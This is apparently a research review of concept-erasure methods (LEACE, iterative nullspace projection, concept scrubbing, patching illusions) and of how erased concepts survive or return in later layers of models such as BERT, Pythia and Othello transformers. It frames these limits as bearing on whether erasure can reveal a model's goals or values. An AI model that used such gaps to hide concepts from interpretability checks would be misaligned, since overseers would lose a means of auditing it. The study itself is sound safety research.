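Jiang repeated the erasure in fine-tuned versions of two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Their layers have 768 numbers per position, and Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions. Even so, only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance. Jiang attributes this to wider layers holding the concept much more redundantly.

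| Task | Model | Refitted probe after erasure | Relative drop | Drop with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On brackets, where chance is 0.09, the probes still recover much of the concept. Jiang treats the drops as lower limits on those that complete erasure would cause. This is reasonable for damage caused by losing the concept, but collateral damage would inflate the drops. The drops also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

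These are small models on artificial tasks, and the concept was always the answer the model had to give. A large language model has thousands of numbers per position, and a concept such as truth may matter to its goals without being the answer. If wider models do hold more copies of a concept, removing one probe direction from a large language model is unlikely to remove the concept, and unchanged behaviour afterwards would be very weak evidence about the model's values.

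### When behaviour changes but the concept does not

Conversely, an edit can change a model's behaviour as if it had altered a concept, even though the concept stays as it was. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for patching, in which a researcher replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt.

Patching along a direction works only if activations differ along it between the two prompts and changes along it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that these properties can come from two unrelated directions. The first, called disconnected, varies with the concept but does not affect later computation. The second, called dormant, could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either one alone does nothing, but patching along their sum transfers some of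 the variation from the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

Their toy network has three hidden units. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third passes the input on. Suppose x is 1 and we patch in the value from a second input, 5, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activations for the two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch adds half of that 4 to each. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had changed to 5, but the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 1.

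Deletion can mislead in the same way. Projecting that direction out of (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output is 0 for every input, even though the third unit still holds x. A researcher who looked only at the output would report a successful erasure, but a refitted probe would still recover x.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The concept was whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They applied it to the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead, where 100% means the two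 names are level.

| What the patch replaced | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction only | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The three patches had similar effects in the residual stream, but in the MLP, replacing one direction had a far larger effect than replacing all the activations. Most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that doesn't change the MLP's output. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output, because the MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

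### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information, and they argue that the test for an illusion also rules out directions that everyone accepts.

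Wu and colleagues use the example of the third unit of the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1). It splits into a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects it, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5. When they patched along only the second part, the output was 1.8, so they got a fifth of the intended change. The test would therefore class the faithful direction as an illusion.

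This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally requires rescaling that part to length one. The output is then 5 and the faithful direction passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction. Either way, the test fails to separate the two directions in the toy network, so this part of the objection holds.

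Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they often reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They note that the measure in the table can exaggerate the effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead falls by about half, but the model's choice stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is still large for one component, since three like it would reverse the answer. They found the same pattern when GPT-2 XL recalled facts, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other pair.

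Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might really contain two subspaces that carry the name's position and normally cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, mainly because the random weights gave the same result and because their argument predicts such a direction in every MLP between two components that share a signal. The result with random weights seems to me the stronger reason.

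 Cancelling subspaces that a trained model had learned would not be expected to survive the replacement of its weights.

Both sides agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got almost the same figures: edits in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and edits in the MLP changed about 4%. Whatever the effect is called, a changed output does not prove that an edit reached the concept it was meant to delete.

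Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, take a position between the two. They show that common edits often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead researchers if the new activations trigger a normally inactive pathway. Whether the difference matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

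They also describe changes that affect the output only in some contexts. In one of their toy networks, an edit leaves a value of 0.5 in a normally inactive unit. The network still predicts class A, as intended, until a second input exceeds 0.75, when it switches to class C. Without the edit, no value of that input below 1 could produce class C. An edit that seems harmless on one set of prompts may therefore change behaviour on another.

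### Redundancy and self-repair

If behaviour survives an edit, the cause may be redundancy, where a second copy of the concept was already in use, or self-repair, where a later component changes its own behaviour after the edit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates these to the distinction between overdetermination and preemption in the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at once and either would have been enough to break it, the outcome is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle had she not thrown. Mueller counts backup heads and the hydra effect as examples of preemption.

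Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination among the components of a large language model. When components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Mueller left open how the distinction between overdetermined and additive effects applies to erasing concepts.

A probe retrained on the edited layer's activations can detect redundancy. Those activations are computed only from the original ones, so any information the probe finds was present before the edit. But the probe cannot show whether self-repair also happened, because self-repair takes place in later layers. Measuring how each later component's direct effect changes between the intact and edited models distinguishes the two.

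Suppose an edit deletes one of two copies of a concept, and the score of an answer stays at 3. If component B was reading the surviving copy all along, it contributes 3 before and after the edit, and nothing has been repaired. If component A was reading the deleted copy, its contribution falls from 3 to 0, and B's rises from 0 to 3. A probe refitted after the edit gives the same result in both cases, so the repair is visible only in the change in B's contribution. B needs the surviving copy to compensate for A, so self-repair can depend on redundancy.

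A model with redundant components can still fail when an edit deletes the directions those components share. In Jiang's bracket transformers, the four attention heads of the first layer attended to open brackets almost identically, and Jiang concludes that no single head is necessary. But all four heads write to the same directions, and deleting 32 of the directions found by the probes removed most of the model's ability.

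*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies Ouro, a transformer that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The paper reports that Ouro kept all 42 of its test answers when the researchers deleted one concept direction in the second loop, but only 6 when they deleted ten directions. The paper's explanation is that when only one direction is deleted, the next loop reconstructs what was removed, which would be self-repair. But the other nine directions may already have held enough of the concept, which would be redundancy. Deleting all ten does not distinguish between these explanations, because they were the directions that best reproduced the whole activation, so deleting them removed much besides the concept. The next loop's output therefore needs to be measured with and without the single deletion. More output in the missing direction after the deletion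 would show self-repair, while unchanged output would favor redundancy.

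## The view that thorough erasure removes the concept

After most of the edits in Jiang's experiments, a linear probe could still recover some information about the concept. *LEACE* gives an exact condition under which no linear probe can recover a concept, and a formula for the smallest edit that meets this condition.

### When no linear probe can succeed

A concept is linearly guarded exactly when every class of inputs has the same average activation. A probe is trained to minimise a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. For standard losses, the penalty for an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Suppose someone replaces each noun's activation with the average for its class, singular or plural. A linear probe's output for an average activation is the average of its outputs for the individual activations, so the replacement cannot raise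 its loss. If the two averages are equal, the probe now receives the same input every time and cannot beat a constant guess, so it could not beat one on the original activations either. If the averages differ, a probe can beat the best constant guess by shifting its prediction slightly according to how far an activation lies along the direction from one average to the other.

An equivalent condition is zero covariance between the activation and the concept. For coordinate x_i and class j, the covariance is

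Cov(x_i, class j) = P(class j) × (average of x_i in class j − overall average of x_i).

This is zero for every class only if all the class averages match.

### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the class averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so while moving the activations as little as possible on average:

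r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, meaning it stretches and rotates them until they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

For a concept with two values, and activations that vary in every direction, the formula simplifies to

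r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where c is the covariance of the activation with the concept and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector c points along the line between the two class averages, while Σ⁻¹c is the direction a least-squares probe would use. LEACE therefore measures the concept along the probe's direction and subtracts it along the line between the averages.

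An example from *LEACE* is small enough to work by hand. The concept z and the first coordinate x₁ are each +1 or −1, independently, and the second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + z. The average activation is (0, 0), and

Σ = [1 1; 1 2], Σ⁻¹ = [2 −1; −1 1], c = (0, 1).

Then Σ⁻¹c = (−1, 1) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 1, so the formula subtracts x₂ − x₁, which is exactly z, from the second coordinate.

| Activation | Concept | After LEACE | After deleting x₂ |
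|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

LEACE and deleting x₂ both remove the concept, but the average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for deletion, because LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that comes from x₁. Projecting out the probe's direction, as Jiang first did, would not remove the concept here. It would move the points to (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and the class averages would still differ.

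LEACE also makes small edits in real models. After LEACE was applied to BERT's embeddings of short biographies, a linear probe predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, whereas iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 and a probe still performed above chance.

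### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased at one layer. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser at every layer. The researcher fits an eraser to the activations entering the first layer, applies it, and runs the edited activations through that layer. They then fit the next eraser to the layer's output and repeat the process through the last layer.

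Fitting all the erasers to the intact model and switching them on together is simpler, but it can fail. Suppose the stream contains a = z and two numbers b and c, each +1 or −1, whose product is z. The next layer writes d = bc − a. In the intact model d is always 0, so a second eraser fitted there does not act on it. Once the first eraser sets a to 0, however, d equals z, and the second eraser leaves it in place. If the second eraser were fitted to the edited activations instead, it would remove d, because d covaries with z there.

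Fitting the erasers in order handles linear regrowth because each eraser removes whatever the previous layer rebuilt in linear form. It does not remove b and c, because neither one on its own covaries with z. The edits also apply to the input of each block of layers, so whatever the last block writes reaches the output unedited.

The original experiment scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models. The researchers used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million more to test them. A separate program supplied the part-of-speech labels. One control removed random subspaces of the same size at every layer. Another used SAL, a method that also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between features. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token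 frequencies.

| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
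| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did a great deal of harm, while random erasure did almost none. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They add that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance, because SAL damages more of the other information in the activations than LEACE does.

The same could be true of LEACE to a lesser degree. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context altogether, which suggests the edits did more than hide parts of speech. In early runs, LEACE made the activations grow without limit at certain layers of some models, and the researchers had to blend it with SAL's projection to prevent this. They also say concept scrubbing still needs tests on much narrower concepts, with checks that behaviour changes in the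 expected way. The experiment therefore shows that scrubbing can have a large effect, but not that it can cleanly remove a concept that a goal depends on.

### Equal averages and different spreads

Linear guardedness constrains only the average activation for each class. Suppose an activation is 2 or −2 for true statements and 1 or −1 for false ones, with equal probability. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way assigns a probability of 50% to every statement. Squaring the activation still separates the two classes, since it gives 4 for true statements and 1 for false ones. An MLP layer can do something similar with two neurons, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. Their sum is 2 for every true statement and 1 for every false one.

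Strictly, the guarantee applies to the probe's loss, not its accuracy. In this example, someone who set a threshold by hand and called every activation above 1.5 "true" would be right 75% of the time.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found this kind of remnant in DINOv2, an image model (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). They trained the model to tell land birds from water birds, with pictures whose background always matched the type of bird, and used LEACE to erase the background concept at layer 9 during training. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random picture with one background above a random picture with the other, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

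At the edited layer, the original probe scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. LEACE had made the average activations for the two backgrounds equal, but the activations still varied in different directions around that average. When Fel and colleagues applied the erasure at the last layer instead, the nonlinear probe could no longer detect the background either, so what remains of the background depends on which layer is edited.

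They trace such remnants to how ordinary neurons work. Suppose the concept b is 1 or −1, another feature a is 2 or −2, and a neuron outputs a + b when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the stream also contains b, LEACE deletes that copy and subtracts b/2 from the neuron's output.

| a | b | Neuron's output | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
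| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average after the edit is 1 for both values of b. But when b is 1, the output is always 1.5 away from that average, and when b is −1, it is always 0.5 away. So an eraser can leave a nonlinear trace even if nothing in the model has adapted to the erasure. In a small network that Fel and colleagues built, a nonlinear probe explained 98% of the variation in the erased feature immediately after the first erasure.

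A model does not necessarily use such a trace. Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer above the edit in their small network and retrained the network. A nonlinear probe could still read the feature, but the network's accuracy fell to 50%. In a transformer, however, most edits have many nonlinear layers above them.

### Leakage within subgroups

LEACE equalises averages over all the data used to fit it, but the averages can still differ within a part of that data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is sometimes unavoidable. Its main example uses chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

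Suppose a score for the diagnosis averages 1 for images of collapsed lungs and 0 for all other images, and contains no further information about tubes. Then it averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. Because these averages differ, a linear probe can use the score to predict whether an image has a tube. Any edit that makes the averages equal must either remove the linear signal for the diagnosis or shift the score within the diagnosis groups depending on whether there is a tube. In the second case, a linear probe can distinguish images with a tube from those without one in at least one of the groups.

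He and colleagues compared LEACE with a version they call TC-LEACE, which equalises averages within each diagnosis group and leaves the overall difference alone. The scores in the table mean the same as in the bird experiment.

| What the probe predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube within diagnosis groups, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
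| Diagnosis, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Neither method hid the tube. LEACE lowered the linear score for the diagnosis by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for TC-LEACE. Some of the linear leakage occurs because an eraser fitted to one sample works less well on another. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same embeddings they tested, a linear probe still scored 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483.

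They found the same pattern in photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE, the better of the two probes scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within groups. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the mathematics requires. It would score 0.5 however much the edit had left in place, so a useful check needs new data and a nonlinear probe.

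The results for gender in BERT may be a case of the same problem in text. *LEACE* measured the gap in how well a classifier recognised the professions of men and women in the same job. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings. The erasure had equalised the average embeddings of men and women overall, but not within each profession.

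This kind of leak can occur even when the edited activation is completely independent of the concept. Suppose the activation is 1 when a statement is either true or about medicine, but not both, and 0 otherwise. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are about medicine, the activation alone gives no information about truth. But a layer that gets the topic from another token position can still compute whether the statement is true. A researcher who erases truth using general text and then tests the model only on medical questions may be testing a model that can still distinguish true statements from false ones.

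### Removing the nonlinear traces

Several recent methods try to remove more than the differences between class averages. *MANCE* (2026) applies LEACE, deletes the two directions in which the spreads of the classes differ most, and then uses a nonlinear procedure on what remains. It does not choose directions using more complicated differences because these are hard to estimate reliably from about 7,000 examples.

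Removing simple traces of a concept can also add complicated ones. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived a formula for removing everything a quadratic probe could use. They applied it to sets of images and trained new networks to recognise the erased classes. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly, but more sophisticated ones learned to use higher-order information that the erasure had introduced.

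A more ambitious aim is to make the edited activations statistically independent of the concept, so that no probe could recover it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. On their three datasets, nonlinear probes scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods and close to chance after theirs.

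This erasure also removed other information, as Simai and colleagues found when they tested it on BERT's embeddings of biographies. When Akbari and colleagues' method had reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about chance, profession could be predicted with an accuracy of only about 56%, or 61% if the method was given the professions during erasure. With Simai and colleagues' own method, profession could be predicted with an accuracy of about 74%. Their method trains one network to compress each activation and a second to reconstruct it from the compressed version plus the value of the concept. Because the second network receives the concept separately, the compressed version does not need to contain it, and training penalizes any information about the concept that remains there.

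Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is independent of the concept, then the compressed version contains everything in the activation except the concept. Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information. They note that without this assumption, it may be impossible to erase the concept and preserve everything else. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damage unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

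How much erasing a concept harms other predictions seems to depend on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from embeddings harmed predictions of profession less in newer models than in BERT. The harm was mild for DeepSeek-LLM-7B when the erasure method had access to the professions. They take this as a sign that part of the harm comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession, rather than from the link between the two in the world.

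These experiments mostly trained new classifiers on edited embeddings and did not run the rest of the language model on them. This matters for simulated concept elimination because the model's later layers cannot use a compressed activation directly. Simai and colleagues can convert it back to a usable form by giving every activation the same chosen value of the concept, such as non-toxic. They did this at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. They added only the difference between the two reconstructions, because replacing the whole activation at every step lets errors build up. At the strongest setting, the toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.163 to 0.018, but its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 6.86.

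### Too little or too much

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure damage to other abilities one concept at a time. They score how much better a probe for a concept does than a constant guess, then erase a different concept with LEACE and score the probe again. If the improvement over guessing falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the interference is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75, so erasing one concept has removed three quarters of what a probe could detect about the other. Pont and Garth avoided some of this damage by separating the unwanted concept from the task before applying existing erasure methods. This raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of inputs by 21.89 percentage points on average, while leaving a similar amount of the concept behind.

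*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) warns that nonlinear edits in particular may harm information unrelated to the concept, so it uses only projections. For a concept like truth, much of the related information is hard to separate from the concept itself. True statements are probably more familiar to a language model than false ones, and more consistent with the rest of its training text. If an eraser leaves familiarity intact, that familiarity can still be used to guess which statements are true. Removing every trace of truth therefore removes some familiarity as well, and the model may then act differently because it no longer recognises common facts, whatever its goals.

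Unchanged behaviour would therefore be more informative after a broad erasure than after a narrow one, but a broader erasure is also more likely to make the model behave incoherently.

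## Whether an erased concept returns in later layers

A model may not have lost a concept even if no probe can read it just after an edit, because later layers keep changing the residual stream. The four explanations for unchanged behaviour have different implications for those layers. If spare components rebuild the concept, a probe should find it again in a later layer. If the edit only reduced other components' opposition to the behaviour, the behaviour can survive without the concept returning. If the edit missed a copy, a retrained probe should already find the concept at the edited layer. If the erasure was thorough, no later layer should contain it. Output scores cannot distinguish these explanations, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether networks replace missing features. A more direct test is to erase a concept at one layer and train new probes on every later layer.

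### How a concept could come back

A layer can only use what is in the residual stream when it runs, so a concept that returns must have survived the edit, either at another token position or in a form that the eraser did not remove.

In the first case, an attention head can bring the erased concept back. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) points out that attention heads can recover information from another position many layers after it was written there.

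In the second case, an MLP layer may recompute the concept from related features. Suppose a layer represents two nouns and two verbs with four numbers, one for each word. A researcher projects out the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which separates nouns from verbs.

| Word | Before the edit | After the edit | Combined output of two later neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
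| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| ran | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25) | 0 |
| sat | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.75) | 0 |

If the four words are equally common, nouns and verbs now have the same average, so no linear probe beats a constant guess. But the four words are still distinct, so later neurons can tell them apart. One outputs the amount by which the first number exceeds 0.5, which happens only for "dog". Another does the same with the second number, which exceeds 0.5 only for "cat". The sum of the two outputs again separates nouns from verbs.

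A later layer may also amplify a weak copy that the edit left behind, such as the copies Jiang found after deleting one direction. Amplification can make the concept more useful to the rest of the model, but it should not make the concept much easier for a linear probe to read, because a probe can give a small signal a large weight. If a linear probe fails at the edited layer but succeeds at a later one, attention or a nonlinear computation is the more likely cause.

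### Amnesic probing in BERT

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to remove six linguistic properties from BERT. Two were part-of-speech labels, a coarse set of 12 and a fine set of 45. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, and named-entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places. The last two mark where phrases start and end. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random.

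| Property | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 133 | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
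| Phrase end | 22 | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

These edits came after the last of BERT's 12 layers, with only the step that chooses a word still to come, so no later layer could restore what they removed. The result for dependency labels is weak evidence about grammar, because the edit removed 738 of 768 directions and a random edit of that size did nearly as much harm. The contrast was clearer for the other properties. How easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much harm removing it did.

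As a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the edits had removed more than the property. They supplied the correct labels alongside the edited activations and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.26% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.78% for dependency labels, so the dependency edit had also removed other information. These figures make the edits look somewhat more selective than they were, because adding labels and retraining improved even the unedited model by three to four points.

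When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.55%. Most of the harm fell on grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

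### Recovery across BERT's layers

Elazar and colleagues erased a property at one layer, ran the rest of the network, and trained a new probe on each later layer. They did this for the four properties that took the fewest directions to erase. For coarse parts of speech, the result depended on whether the word was masked in BERT's input.

When the words were visible, later layers largely recovered information erased in any of the first seven layers. Immediately after the erasure, a linear probe could do at most about one percentage point better than always guessing the most common answer, which is right 31.76% of the time. Probes on later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points lower than in the intact model. Erasure in the second part of the network had a more lasting effect, with later probes losing 16.57 to 46.39 points.

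The pattern reversed for hidden words. After an erasure at layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1%, compared with 84.40% at the end of the intact model. The model recovered more easily from erasures in the upper layers.

A possible explanation is that a visible word usually reveals its own part of speech, so later layers can recompute it from whatever identifies the word, as in the example of "dog" and "cat". When the word is hidden, its part of speech has to come from the context. Attention could also have contributed, because the experimenters did not edit the special tokens that BERT adds to every text. They did not test these explanations and say the pattern needs further research. The other three properties showed no consistent pattern with hidden words.

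Erasing coarse parts of speech tended to harm BERT's word prediction most where later layers recovered little of the erased information or had no chance to recover any. With visible words, the harm was greatest at layer 11, where prediction fell about 41 points more than when random directions were removed. With hidden words, it was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12. This is what we would expect if BERT depends on parts of speech and can recompute them after some erasures, although the number of directions removed also varied between layers. So if erasing parts of speech from visible words at an early layer changes little, that does not show that BERT can predict words without them.

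### The rerun with mean projection and LEACE

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the final-layer tests for the three properties whose original data they could obtain. Mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, and LEACE each removed one direction per class, or 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. The iterative method removed 779, 765 and 240. The table gives the accuracy of predicting visible words, which was 94.12% in the intact model.

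| Property | Iterative method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 86.82% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 70.96% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 90.18% |

The iterative method failed its control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones it had selected. Mean projection and LEACE both passed, since removing the same small number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher. Supplying the correct labels after either method brought accuracy back to almost 97%. BERT does use these properties to predict words, but much less than the original figures suggested. Most of the earlier fall in accuracy for dependency labels came from damage to other information.

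The rerun did not include the test on later layers, so it is unknown whether BERT would restore parts of speech after LEACE. It might, because LEACE's narrower edit leaves more related features from which to rebuild them. The erased background also returned in Fel and colleagues' image model.

### Reading the concept from another position

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence for the attention route. The researchers gave BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" with the verb hidden, and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". They then erased grammatical number either at the noun "boy" or at the position of the hidden verb.

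Erasing grammatical number at the verb lowered task accuracy only after layer 9, while erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy only up to layer 8. In the earlier layers, information about number is still moving from the noun to the verb, so it can replace what an edit removes at the verb. New probes on the later layers showed that accuracy fell where the information did not return.

Most of the information about the noun's number reached the verb indirectly. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10%. When they stopped every position from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by up to about 40%, so other words must have carried the information to the verb. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect.

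Applying the same eraser at every position might still fail, because BERT represents number differently in nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues found that an eraser fitted to verbs did not hurt BERT's performance when applied to the noun, nor did one fitted to nouns when applied to the verb.

A similar correction occurs in a small transformer trained on Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the eight-layer model on lists of moves, with no description of the board. A nonlinear probe could still read the state of each square from the model's activations. In one example, the researchers changed the colour of a disc in this internal board at the fifth layer, editing only the activations for the most recent move. The original colour was back by the next layer. Li and colleagues attribute such corrections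 to the activations for earlier moves, which still held the unedited board.

Repeating the edit at later layers stopped the correction. Across 1,000 test positions, the model then averaged 0.12 errors in predicting the legal moves for the altered board, compared with 2.68 without an edit. These experiments replaced one fact with another rather than deleting a concept, but they show that a model can undo a change to its representation of the world within one layer if the evidence for the old representation is still available.

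Some edits at a single layer do last. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers that can follow more than one version of Othello. Rotating the residual stream at any one of layers 1 to 7, from the coordinates used for the classic game to those used for a variant called Iago, made the remaining layers continue with Iago. Unlike the change to a single disc, the rotation converted the whole state of the computation, so there was probably less information left to contradict the edit.

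### Editing one layer or all of them

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found that an erased concept partly returned in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. The concept was whether the model had memorised the passage it was reading, such as the opening of a common software licence. They trained a probe to distinguish memorised passages from paraphrases and tested it on passages it had not seen. They then subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe on two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised. The difference was 0.643 after the fourth layer. Deleting the probe's direction there reduced the difference to 0.161, but it had partly recovered by the sixth layer.

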